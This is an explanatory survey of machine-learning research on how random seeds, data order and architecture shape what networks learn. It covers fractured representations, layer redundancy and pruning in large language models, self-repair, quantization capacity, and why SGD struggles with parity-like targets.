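Jeevesh Juneja and colleagues found that fine-tuned language models can end up in different basins, and that the basin a model ended up in indicated which of these rules it had learned. On specially designed test sentences, the models in one basin behaved as if word order didn't matter, while those in another relied on syntax.

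The effect of the random seed depends on the training data. In 2024 Tian Qin, Naomi Saphra and David Alvarez-Melis trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. For simple sentences, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gives the right answer, but "The dog that can swim will bark" requires moving the second one. Models learned the correct rule from complex sentences and the first-verb shortcut from simple ones. Runs with different seeds disagreed mainly when the data fell between these two cases.

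### When the seed decides what a model can do

Seeds can also change how long a network takes to learn. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained 40 networks per task with different seeds and recorded 14 statistics of their weights, such as their overall size. They then fitted a model that sorts the checkpoints of all runs into a few recurring states, which shows the sequence of states each run passed through.

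When they trained transformers to add modulo 113, the task in which Neel Nanda and colleagues had studied grokking, the runs split up early:

| Route out of the first state | Runs | Average time until the network generalized |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 2 | 1,810 epochs |
| Most common | 34 | 2,950 epochs |
| Longest | 4 | 5,450 epochs |

If all the runs had stopped after 4,000 epochs, most networks would have been able to add, but a few would probably have seemed unable to learn addition.

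By contrast, all 40 runs of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 took the same route. When Hu and colleagues removed the network's normalization and skip connections, its runs split between routes too, and those on the slow route took about twice as long. Adding normalization to networks that grok had the opposite effect. Whether the seed matters therefore depends on the architecture, the training method and the task. But the maps use only weight statistics, so two networks on the same route could still compute different functions.

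In 2025, Oskar van der Wal and colleagues trained Pythia language models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, using nine new random seeds for each size. Most runs went through the same phases of training and reached similar benchmark scores, with a few outliers.

Rosie Zhao and colleagues studied abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. They found that on some tasks, such as handling longer inputs than those in training, scores across seeds form two groups, one high and one low. Suppose a run scores 90% if it acquires the ability and 10% if it doesn't, and making the model larger raises the chance of acquiring it from 20% to 60%. The average score then rises from 26% to 58%, but someone who trains one model of each size may see a jump from 10% to 90%, or no change. Developers rarely train a large model more than once, so they can't tell whether a missing ability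 is beyond a model of that size or whether this particular run failed to acquire it.

Both findings can hold at once. An overall benchmark score averages over many abilities, and so it can be steady while individual abilities vary.

### Reversing the order of two tasks

In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) tested whether early training still affects two networks after long training on identical data. Both networks in a pair started from the same weights. One trained on the digits 0 to 4 and then on 5 to 9, and the other did the reverse. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same batches in the same order. A pair counted as matched once both networks were at least 97% accurate and within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Of 20 pairs, 16 matched within 10,000 steps.

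Mutlu compared the representations using centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA computes how similar each network's activations are for every pair of images, then measures how well the two sets of similarities agree. Reordering the units doesn't change CKA, so permutation symmetry can't explain a difference. The reported score is 1 minus the average CKA of two layers, so it is zero if the networks agree perfectly.

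The matched pairs had an average score of 0.139 and disagreed on 3.06% of predictions. After 10,000 steps, each network misclassified about 1.5% of the test digits, and the two disagreed on 2.7%. If these figures come from the same images, the networks made almost entirely different mistakes.

The difference persisted with more training. In five pairs trained for 50,000 steps, the score was 0.153 after 10,000 steps and 0.190 at the end. The difference also appeared when both tasks used all ten digits, upright in one and rotated by 90° in the other. With leaky ReLU, which lets some gradient through units that would otherwise be inactive, the score after 50,000 steps was 0.115, compared with 0.155 for ReLU. The score was lower with leaky ReLU in all five pairs, but the average reduction was not statistically significant.

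Mutlu also trained new linear classifiers on the networks' activations. With 500 examples per digit, the classifiers did almost equally well on both kinds of network, so both contained the information needed for the task. With 50 examples per digit, the classifiers did 0.6 percentage points better on the networks that had seen 0 to 4 first.

The experiment has no baseline for ordinary variation between runs, because no pairs differ only in random seed or in the order of the same data. Such pairs would also score above zero, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 0.139 comes from reversing the tasks. The work is a single-author preprint, and all of it uses one small network design on MNIST.

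### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that standard training tends to produce worse representations, not merely different ones. According to their fractured entangled representation hypothesis, a trained network often handles one regularity with several separate mechanisms (fractured), and these interfere with the mechanisms for unrelated regularities (entangled). Their ideal is a unified factored representation, which has one mechanism for each regularity and no interference between the mechanisms for independent regularities.

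The function |x| illustrates the difference between unified and fractured networks. A unified network could compute k × (ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)) with a single weight k, so changing k changes the slope on both sides. A fractured network has a separate weight for each side, so a steeper slope learned from positive inputs doesn't carry over to negative ones. If the network also uses units such as ReLU(x + 1), which is active on part of the negative side, training on positive inputs can distort the negative side. Fracture is a kind of redundancy, but each piece handles different inputs, so deleting one would lose part of the function.

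The main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. It showed visitors 15 images at a time and made variations of the ones they picked. Each image came from a small network that took a pixel's position and returned its color. Breeding changed both the network's weights and its wiring. One of the results was a picture of a skull.

Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network as an ordinary layered network that computes the same function. They then used SGD to train a network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull. The pictures produced by the two networks look identical. Because the only input is a position in the picture, each hidden unit's activation can also be displayed as a picture. In the evolved network, these patterns become symmetric in the early layers and stay that way, and separate units correspond to features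 such as the eyes and mouth. In the SGD network, the patterns are not symmetric until the output layer.

They then varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture, which they call a weight sweep. In the evolved network, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the SGD network, every sweep just distorted the picture. They chose the sweeps in the paper to show both networks at their best, and published all the rest. They found the same contrast for two more Picbreeder images, and SGD networks with only ReLU units were fractured too.

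This comparison may not generalize. Picbreeder's users kept choosing images with interesting variations, which favored networks that respond well to changes in their weights. SGD did not select for this. The target also came from an evolved network, so a compact solution certainly existed, which may not be true of other data. And the training set contained every pixel, so storing the two halves separately carried no penalty. A language model can't store an answer to every possible input, which makes reusing mechanisms more useful. Kumar and colleagues call the analogy with language models imperfect, and they don't claim that every use of SGD leads to fracture.

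Ordinary tests would miss the problem. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes it as a gap between observation and intervention, because two representations can be equivalent on the observed data and still respond differently when someone changes part of them.

### Replies and tests

If the skull network is well organized because of its evolved wiring, SGD might do better starting from that wiring. Do, Shah and colleagues tested this in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) by keeping the evolved connections and training new weights. Some units developed symmetric patterns, but training never reached the evolved solution.

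They also suspected that redundancy was hiding structure in ordinary trained networks. They repeatedly deleted one of any two units with very similar activations and retrained the rest, which reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343. The remaining units had clearer and more symmetric patterns. Three other pruning methods did not produce such patterns at the same size, and the result also depended on having the right number of layers for each image.

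Their measure is the share of weights that can change slightly with the picture still recognizable to a vision-language model. This is a rough measure because a weight that barely affects the picture would also count.

*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) tested whether a network's representation affects later learning. Lehman and Stanley repeatedly fine-tuned networks on part of their inputs, first toward a variation of the original function and then back. For |x|, they trained only on positive inputs and measured the error on negative ones. Networks built by hand to be unified forgot much less than networks trained with SGD. In a similar test with images, Picbreeder networks also forgot much less than SGD-trained networks. But if the new slope was too far from the old one, gradient descent broke the unified network as well.

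Both authors helped propose the hypothesis and also worked on *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method meant to improve the representations learned by gradient descent. The method trains a small second network to compress and reconstruct the main network's activations. The main network is trained to do its task while keeping its activations easy to compress, which favors regular patterns. A network trained this way to draw a Picbreeder butterfly had visibly more regular units. In a small transformer learning division modulo 97, grokking took about one-twelfth as many steps as with weight decay alone, though this comparison doesn't count the second network's computation. The results suggest that fracture depends on the training objective and is not an unavoidable result of gradient descent.

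The evidence in large language models is indirect, because there is no evolved language model to compare them with. Kumar and colleagues cite GPT-3, from 2020, which correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three out of three trials but always got 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They take this as a sign of separate mechanisms for counting different things. But a shared mechanism could make the same mistake if it received a less reliable signal for the animals. They also say such hints fade in larger models, which they think may be just as fractured internally.

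Studies of how language models do arithmetic have found evidence of both fragmented and shared mechanisms. In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that several language models use a collection of narrow rules, each triggered by certain patterns in the numbers, rather than one general method. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku reuses the same features for adding in different contexts, such as sums and the dates of journal volumes. A model could do both by using the same collection of narrow rules wherever it needs to add.

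### The case for convergence

Some mechanisms do form reliably. The best-known example is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If a text contains "Mary Shelley" and later "Mary" again, the head raises the probability of "Shelley". Catherine Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that transformers of many sizes develop these heads in a short window early in training. Neel Nanda, a co-author, cited this finding as evidence against path dependence in a comment on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*. He added that in his experience the timing is very sensitive to how the model encodes the positions of tokens. Two models that develop induction heads at similar times may still have different numbers of them or use them in different ways.

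In *Same features, different encodings*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and Stapleton compared networks that grokked with networks whose training and test loss improved together, using three simple tasks, including modular addition and MNIST. Both groups learned the same features, but some networks encoded them up to ten times more efficiently than others. In this case, the training path affected how much of the network a solution used.

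The broadest claim of convergence is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh (2024) sets out in his doctoral thesis, *Parsimonious Principles of Deep Neural Networks*. Under this hypothesis, the representations of AI systems converge on a common one as the systems become more capable, even between models of images and models of text. One proposed reason is that they all learn from data that the same world produced. Fewer representations suit a system that has to handle more tasks, and larger networks are more likely to find the best one. Deep networks also favor simple solutions, which should steer separate runs toward the same one.

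Part of Huh's evidence for this last point is an experiment that trained ReLU networks of different depths on linear functions. Shallow networks reached zero training loss but deep ones did not, and the gap was larger for functions that combine many independent directions. A preference for simplicity can therefore make runs more alike while keeping them from reaching the lowest loss.

To test the hypothesis, Huh and three colleagues listed each input's nearest neighbors, the inputs that a model represents most similarly, and counted how many appeared on both models' lists. If each list has ten neighbors chosen from about a thousand inputs, unrelated models would share about 1% of them. Agreement between language and vision models rose with the language models' ability, but the highest score was only 0.16, where 1 means identical lists. They left open whether the remaining gap is noise or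 a real difference between the models.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues checked how much of the reported convergence comes from the measures themselves. If two networks with d units each respond to n inputs with pure random noise, their CKA is about d/(n + d). For 1,024 inputs, that is 0.11 with 128 units and 0.80 with 4,096, so wider models look more alike even if they have nothing in common. Depth can also raise the score, because researchers often compare all pairs of layers and report the best match, and deeper models have more pairs that could match well by chance.

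To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one model many times, so that the two models' activations no longer came from matching inputs, and used the resulting scores as a baseline. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend toward greater similarity in larger models then largely disappeared for CKA and other measures of overall geometry. The models still had similar sets of nearest neighbors, but the distances to those neighbors differed. Gröger and colleagues see this as a reason to weaken the hypothesis, not reject it.

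The language models in this comparison had between 0.56 and 7.1 billion parameters, according to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which repeats the comparison with additional models of up to 30 billion. All of them are small or old by current standards. If the convergence continues with scale, frontier models should be more alike than these were.

Even perfect agreement about neighbors would not settle the dispute over fractured representations. Copying every unit in a layer multiplies all distances by the same factor and leaves each input's nearest neighbors unchanged, so this measure can't detect duplicates. It also can't show whether a network draws both halves of a skull with one mechanism or two. Because the measure averages over many inputs, two models could agree almost completely and still differ on the few sentences that show whether a model learned a rule about word order or a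 shortcut.

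## From 2023: redundant layers and parts in large language models

To find out how much of a large language model is redundant, researchers went back to deleting parts, because comparing two models does not show this. They deleted whole layers, and they also disabled single components to see how the rest of the model responded.

### A running sum

The residual stream is the shared vector that all of a transformer's layers read from and add to, with one such vector for each token. If xₗ is the vector that enters layer l, and fₗ is what the layer computes, then

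xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + fₗ(xₗ)

The final vector is the token's initial encoding plus everything the layers have added, and the model makes its prediction from this sum.

Deleting a layer removes one term from the sum. The next layer still receives the kind of vector it can process, but the input to every later layer changes. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, reasoned that a layer can be removed if its output is very similar to its input, and that removing a late layer should do less harm than removing an early one because fewer layers depend on it.

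Late layers tend to change the stream less than early ones even before training. Most language models use pre-layer normalization (Pre-LN), in which each layer reads a copy of the stream rescaled to a standard size, so the vector it adds doesn't get bigger as the stream grows. Suppose the stream starts with length 1 and each layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. The stream has length 2 when it enters the 4th layer, which turns it by 27°. It has length 8 when it enters the 64th, which turns it by only 7°. *ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) derives the same trend for a transformer with random weights.

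### Deleting whole layers

Gromov and colleagues measured the angle between the vectors entering and leaving each block of n consecutive layers, averaged over many texts. They deleted the block with the smallest angle, then briefly fine-tuned the model on ordinary web text to "heal" it. They did this for seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters.

Their main test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with four options each. As they deleted more layers, accuracy stayed nearly flat and then dropped suddenly to the level of guessing. The drop came after they removed 45 to 55% of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models. The blocks that mattered least were usually late in the network, but the last layer was essential. With healing, deleting layers from the second-to-last backward worked almost as well as choosing them by angle.

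Men and colleagues scored each layer separately by how much it changes the direction of the stream, and deleted those with the lowest scores. They did not retrain the models in their main comparison, which removed about a quarter of the parameters:

| Test | Llama 2 7B, full | Llama 2 7B, pruned | Llama 2 13B, full | Llama 2 13B, pruned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 45.4 | 44.0 | 55.0 | 54.7 |
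| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a text) | 71.6 | 74.7 | 82.4 | 62.5 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 71.3 | 53.0 | 74.8 | 66.6 |
| XSum (writing summaries) | 19.4 | 0.7 | 23.5 | 17.6 |

After pruning, the larger model's score on BoolQ is about what it would get by always answering yes. Averaged over 13 tests, the pruned models kept 86% and 92% of their original scores. These averages understate the loss, because the full models already scored no better than chance on two of the tests, so pruning could hardly lower those scores.

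Llama 2 70B's scores on HellaSwag and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell as soon as Gromov and colleagues deleted any layers. They suggest that early layers store knowledge and late ones do more complex computation such as reasoning. Men and colleagues noticed that performance dropped more on writing tasks than on multiple-choice tasks, and suspected that errors accumulate from token to token. If a model gets each of 100 tokens right with probability 99.9%, it gets all of them right about 90% of the time. At 99% per token, this falls to about 37%.

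Gromov and colleagues tested whether long answers were the problem by having the pruned model reason in writing before it answered MMLU questions. Its accuracy again held up under moderate pruning. This counts against accumulated errors as a general explanation, although a model can write a clumsy sentence and still choose the right multiple-choice answer, while one wrong digit can make a whole calculation wrong. Neither explanation accounts well for the HellaSwag result, because HellaSwag doesn't require long answers or much step-by-step reasoning.

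### What a steady score can hide

Perplexity, the exponential of the loss per token, often reveals damage that MMLU scores don't. Men and colleagues removed layers making up 27% of a compressed version of Llama 2 7B. Its MMLU score barely changed, from 43.2 to 43.4, but it became far worse at predicting text, with perplexity rising from 8 to 41 (a rise in loss from 2.1 to 3.7).

Even a test of the average loss can miss a part that matters only for rare inputs. If a layer is needed for one token in 10,000, and deleting it raises the loss on those tokens by 5, the average loss rises by only 0.0005. But the model would no longer work for someone who uses it for that kind of text.

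Which layers look redundant also depends on the test. According to *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), Kim and colleagues found that year that the pattern of redundancy in Llama and Qwen models can change substantially with the objective used to rank the layers. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) deleted attention layers from Llama 2 and measured how well explanations of the model's answers identified the words that had influenced those answers. Deleting 12 attention layers lowered one such score from 0.28 to 0.08 on BoolQ and raised it from 0.09 to 0.22 on another task. These changes did not necessarily follow the changes in accuracy.

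Some removable parts seem to be idle much of the time. An attention head has to distribute a total weight of 1 over the tokens it can see, and many heads put nearly all of it on the marker that begins the text. One common explanation is that this lets a head have almost no effect when it has nothing useful to add. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models stay close to their normal accuracy without such heads, most of which are in late layers. An idle head is spare capacity rather than a copy of another head. A head that is idle on most texts may still be active on a few that the test doesn't include.

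### Do models use their depth?

A layer can only use results from earlier layers, so depth limits how many dependent steps a model can carry out before it produces a token. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, asked whether models use their depth for such steps. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on math problems, then again with one layer skipped, and measured how much each later layer's contribution changed.

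Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed what later layers did. Skipping one in the second half had much less effect on later layers, although it affected the model's next-token prediction about as much. When they skipped a layer only on the earlier tokens of a text, layers in the second half had hardly any effect on later tokens, except for a few at the top. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the current prediction through largely independent adjustments. This explains how late layers can improve the loss and still be easy to remove.

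They also expected harder problems to use later layers, but the average depth of the important layers was the same for easy and hard math problems, and did not depend on how many facts a question required in sequence.

Finally, they trained linear maps to predict the activations of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the much smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers matched best at the same relative depth, such as a quarter of the way through each model. They interpret this as the larger model spreading the same computation over more layers. But the match is only approximate, and what the maps failed to predict could include a small but important computation that the smaller model lacks.

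The main experiments used ten math problems, and the comparison across difficulty levels used 20 examples for each. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) reached similar conclusions in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, which studied Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models had more effective layers, but the share of layers that were effective stayed about the same. Models trained to reason at length used no more of their depth than their base models, which suggests that they reason better because they write out more steps.

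Depth can still be useful when late layers are weak. Among 132 open models that Csordás and colleagues compared, deeper ones generally performed better. Transformers can also use different depths for different problems. When the researchers trained small transformers from scratch on math alone, later steps of a calculation used more layers. The effect was stronger when they did not train the models to predict the questions, and stronger still in a design that reuses the same weights in several layers, so that a skill learned for an early layer is also available later. They looked at only four examples, but the result suggests that training data and architecture can change how much depth a model uses.

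### The curse of depth

*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the weak late layers to Pre-LN. As the stream grows, the rescaling divides it by a larger number, so a given change in the stream has less effect on what a layer adds, and late layers pass on their input almost unchanged. *Mix-LN* (2024) compared two small models that differed in their normalization. Most layers after the first could be removed from the Pre-LN model with little loss, whereas the late layers were the distinctive ones in the Post-LN model, which rescales the stream itself after each addition.

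But Post-LN is hard to train in deep networks. If the stream and a layer's addition each have length 1 and are perpendicular, their sum has length √2, and rescaling the sum to length 1 divides both parts by √2. After 20 steps, the original vector has shrunk by a factor of about 1,000. The gradient shrinks in the same way as it travels back to the early layers, so they learn slowly, which is why developers moved to Pre-LN.

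In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) trained Pre-LN models that differed only in their number of layers. They replaced each layer in turn with its best linear approximation and counted the layer as effective if the replacement raised the loss by more than 10%.

| Layers | Parameters | Effective layers | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
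| 12 | 0.9 billion | 12 | 13.72 |
| 16 | 1.2 billion | 13 | 13.65 |
| 24 | 1.7 billion | 15 | 13.53 |
| 32 | 2.3 billion | 18 | 13.47 |

(Elsewhere in the paper they give lower shares of effective layers, 75% for the 12-layer model and 53% for the 32-layer one.)

The threshold of 10% of the loss is high. For these models it is about 0.26, while going from 12 to 32 layers lowers the loss by less than 0.02. A layer could therefore contribute ten times as much as the 20 extra layers combined and still count as ineffective. The small gain from those extra layers is better evidence that the deeper models use their parameters poorly.

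*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* proposes a remedy called LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the rescaled input to layer l by 1/√l. It reports that models from 130 million to 7 billion parameters pretrain better with this scaling than with ordinary Pre-LN, and that the advantage carries over to fine-tuning. The scaling slows the growth of the stream, but it also makes each late layer's addition smaller. In the earlier example with perpendicular additions, the 64th layer would add a vector of length 0.125 to a stream of length 2.4, or about 5%, compared with 12.5% without scaling. Any benefit must therefore come from what happens during training, when the stream can grow much faster than in this example.

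*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that LayerNorm Scaling did not improve the use of depth on three diagnostics. Models that started shallow and gained layers during training did use more of their depth. So the order in which a network gains its layers can affect how computation is divided among them, even when the final architecture is the same.

Muhtar and colleagues recommend several methods that reduce how many weights or connections are active, such as stronger weight decay, longer training texts and layers that use only some of their parts for each token. A 32-layer model with 1.2 billion parameters trained this way scored 4.6 percentage points higher on benchmarks than a naively trained one. Csordás and colleagues suggest instead that weight decay keeps late layers weak by preventing their weights from growing enough to match the stream. In Muhtar and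 colleagues' measurements, stronger weight decay was associated with less growth of the stream and more effective layers.

Chen and Wei (2026) returned to Post-LN in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, but changed how the stream is carried past each layer, aiming to keep the gradient from vanishing. Their models trained stably with more than 1,000 layers and did better than Pre-LN at every depth from 64 to 1,024. *LayerRoPE* (2026) compared several designs at up to 512 layers. LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while Pre-LN improved up to 256 and was worse again at 512. The paper's own method had the lowest loss at every depth. The inventors of each method reported these gains themselves, and nobody has shown yet that a frontier model would benefit as much.

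### When later parts fill in

Deleting a component can also do little harm because other components compensate for the loss. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A few attention heads copy the right name to the output. When the researchers disabled these heads, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%, because other heads that had contributed little before began copying the name instead.

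Tom McGrath and colleagues found similar behavior in a 7-billion-parameter model in 2023 and named it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. When they disabled an attention layer while the model recalled a fact, a later attention layer often contributed more. Some late layers that normally lower the leading answer's score also lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, so it did not learn to compensate from having parts disabled during training.

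Self-repair is the part of a disabled component's direct contribution that the model restores. If a head adds 2 to the score of the right token but disabling it lowers that score by only 1.5, the model has repaired 25%. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda measured this for single heads on ordinary text in 2024. They found incomplete self-repair in models of several families and sizes. The amount varied a lot between texts, and sometimes the model restored more than the head had contributed.

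They traced part of the effect to the normalization just before the output, which could account for up to 30% of a head's direct contribution. Suppose the final stream has a component of 6 toward the right answer and 8 in a perpendicular direction. Its length is 10, so rescaling it to length 1 leaves a component of 0.6 toward the answer. Removing a head that supplied 2 of the 6 would lower this to 0.4 if the length stayed at 10, but the length also falls, to 8.9, so the result is 0.45. Rescaling therefore offsets about a quarter of the expected loss without any other part of the model changing what it does.

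Self-repair can also happen because a head suppresses a word less. Callum McDougall and colleagues studied a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the score of a word if earlier layers are already predicting it and it appears earlier in the text. If you disable the heads that predict the word, this head lowers its score less. This effect accounted for 39% of the self-repair in one narrow task.

Neither mechanism involves a copy of the missing part. The backup heads in GPT-2 are closer to copies, but they aren't exact duplicates. A backup head changes its contribution when the first head fails, whereas if two duplicates each supplied half of a signal and one were removed, the other would still supply only half.

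Researchers can distinguish these cases by disabling two parts separately and then together:

| Relation between the parts | Effect of disabling either one | Effect of disabling both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each supplies half | ½ | 1 |
| Either one is enough | 0 | 1 |
| Both are necessary | 1 | 1 |

When parts of a network back each other up, disabling them together has a greater effect than the sum of their separate effects. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, measured such effects in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in cells. Disabling two related features together had 74% of the summed effect, and disabling three had 59%. The joint effect of three was greater than the sum in only 7 of 5,000 measurements. Kendiukhov calls this redundancy, and the features' effects do overlap, but backups would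 produce the opposite pattern. The features may depend on each other, or the parts they influence may be able to change only so much. The result may not carry over to language models, where self-repair suggests that at least some backups exist.

### Does more training use up the slack?

If a model has spare parameters, training it on more text might put them to use. Gromov and colleagues raised this possibility to explain why Llama 2 7B tolerated less pruning than the larger versions. All Llama 2 models were trained on about 2 trillion tokens, which is roughly 290 per parameter for the smallest and 29 for the largest. But the larger models also have more layers, so this comparison can't separate the effect of tokens per parameter from the effect of depth.

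Quantization also tests for redundancy, by storing each weight in fewer bits. Using 4 bits instead of 16, for example, leaves 16 possible values instead of 65,536. In Men and colleagues' tests, 4-bit quantization lowered the MMLU score of Llama 2 7B by 0.5 points and layer removal lowered it by 1.4. Together they lowered it by 3.0 or 4.2, depending on which was applied first. Both combined losses were greater than the sum of the separate losses, so the two methods may exploit some of the same redundancy, although Men and colleagues treat them as independent.

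In 2024 Tanishq Kumar and colleagues trained hundreds of small models and found that quantizing a model after training did more damage the more tokens it had seen for its size. Eventually, additional training data made the quantized model worse. Rounding the weights is much like adding noise to them, and Springer and colleagues' overtrained models also became more sensitive to noise. Models trained on more data may use more of the precision of their weights, but high curvature alone can cause this sensitivity, whether or not a network has spare parts.

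Albert Catalan-Tatjer, Niccolò Ajroldi and Jonas Geiping tested the link between quantization error and the amount of training data in 2025, using open training runs with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. Errors rose when the learning rate fell near the end of training, largely regardless of how much data the model had seen. This fits Watts and colleagues' finding that pretraining toward flatter minima reduces the damage from 4-bit quantization. How well a model tolerates quantization therefore depends on how it was trained, and is a poor measure of how much of its capacity it uses.

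A more direct approach is to count how much a model can store. In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies, so they knew how much information the facts contained. The models stored about 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures to each fact and about 2 bits after 1,000. Rounding the weights of the 1,000-exposure models to 8 bits did not reduce the amount stored, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. So in this experiment, more training did use up spare capacity, and the fuller models had little room for coarse rounding.

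In 2025, John Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which a model can only memorize, and measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised it only from 3.5 to 3.8, so most of the extra bits stored nothing. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Llama 3 8B could hold about 29 billion bits. It trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits per token, so it can't have memorized more than a tiny part of its training text. Neither study measured how much of its capacity a model uses after training on ordinary text. But a model trained on this much text has far more to learn than it can store, so any layers that do little waste capacity it could have used, even if deleting them doesn't lower its benchmark scores.

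## From 2023: solutions a network can hold but training does not find

Spare capacity lowers the loss only if training finds a use for it. In *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory*, Kaarel Hänni argues that gradient descent mostly builds structures in which each part lowers the loss as soon as it is added. He imagines a loss surface with two equally deep craters, one isolated and one at the end of a valley. The surface looks the same around both lowest points, but far more starting points lead into the crater with the valley.

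Similarly, if a combination lock has three dials with 100 positions each, and each dial clicks at the right number, you need at most 300 tries to open it. Without the clicks, you may need a million. Hänni gives no measurements to support this argument, but theorists have estimated how much harder the search is without such feedback for one family of functions.

### One variable at a time, or three at once

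Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, consider inputs made of d random values, each +1 or −1. The target depends on only a few of them, and the network has to find out which. Two possible targets are

f = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and g = x₁x₂x₃

Both depend on the same three inputs, but f is much easier to learn. Abbe and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call the leap. When the target's terms are put in order, each term introduces some number of new variables. The leap is the largest of these numbers, under the order that makes it as small as possible. The terms of f can be ordered so that each adds one variable, so its leap is 1. The only term of g introduces all three, so its leap is 3.

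They conjecture that SGD, using a fresh example at each step, needs about d^max(leap − 1, 1) steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors:

| Target | Leap | Predicted steps | With 100 inputs | With 1,000 inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | d | 100 | 1,000 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 2 | d | 100 | 1,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | d² | 10,000 | 1 million |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | d³ | 1 million | 1 billion |

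The difference comes from the size of the first gradients. A hidden unit starts with random weights of about 1/√d. If the target contains x₁ by itself, the unit's weight on x₁ gets a strong gradient immediately. For g, that gradient is proportional to the product of the weights on x₂ and x₃, which is about 1/d. Distinguishing a correlation of size c from noise takes roughly 1/c² examples, so learning g takes about d² examples. With f, the weight on x₁ grows first. The term x₁x₂ then produces a strong gradient for x₂, and x₁x₂x₃ does the same for x₃, so a target with more terms can take less time to learn.

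Abbe and colleagues tested this on a target with four terms, which introduce 1, 4, 4 and 5 new variables. The network had 300 hidden units and 100 inputs. Its test error fell in steps, with long plateaus between them, as it learned one term after another.

The formula is still a conjecture, though a version of it has been proved for certain functions of Gaussian inputs, using a network with one hidden layer whose layers are trained one at a time. The amount of training needed also depends on the method. For functions that depend on a single direction in the input, *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) describes how reusing batches or changing the loss can reduce it below what is predicted for a single pass with the squared loss. Other step-by-step methods have the same difficulty, often more severely. According to *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning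 Estimators* (2024), decision trees that choose one split at a time need a number of examples exponential in d whenever the leap is greater than 1.

### Parity

The function x₁x₂x₃ is a parity, because its value shows whether an even or an odd number of its inputs are −1. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, tested a harder target, the parity of a random subset of d inputs, usually about half of them. Their network had 10d hidden ReLU units, enough to represent any such parity. Learning got harder as d grew, and at around 30 inputs the network did no better than guessing.

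A network with d inputs has 2ᵈ possible subsets of them to consider, and the parities of any two different subsets are uncorrelated. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that, for any weights, the variance of the gradient across possible targets is at most G²/2ᵈ, where G measures how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. With 30 inputs, 2ᵈ is about a billion, so the gradient is almost the same whichever subset is correct. The proof applies to every architecture, and they conclude that a wider or deeper network would not help.

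They did not think that local minima or saddle points caused the failure. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, agree about the minima but suspect that saddle points are a cause. They studied tree tensor networks, which extend linear networks by multiplying signals together where the branches of a tree meet. These networks can represent parities, which gradient descent can't learn efficiently. Every local minimum is global, provided that its weights are the smallest that compute its function. But near a half-learned parity of n inputs, there is a saddle from which the loss falls no faster than the distance moved to the power n/2. With 30 inputs, a step of 0.1 would lower the loss by about 10⁻¹⁵.

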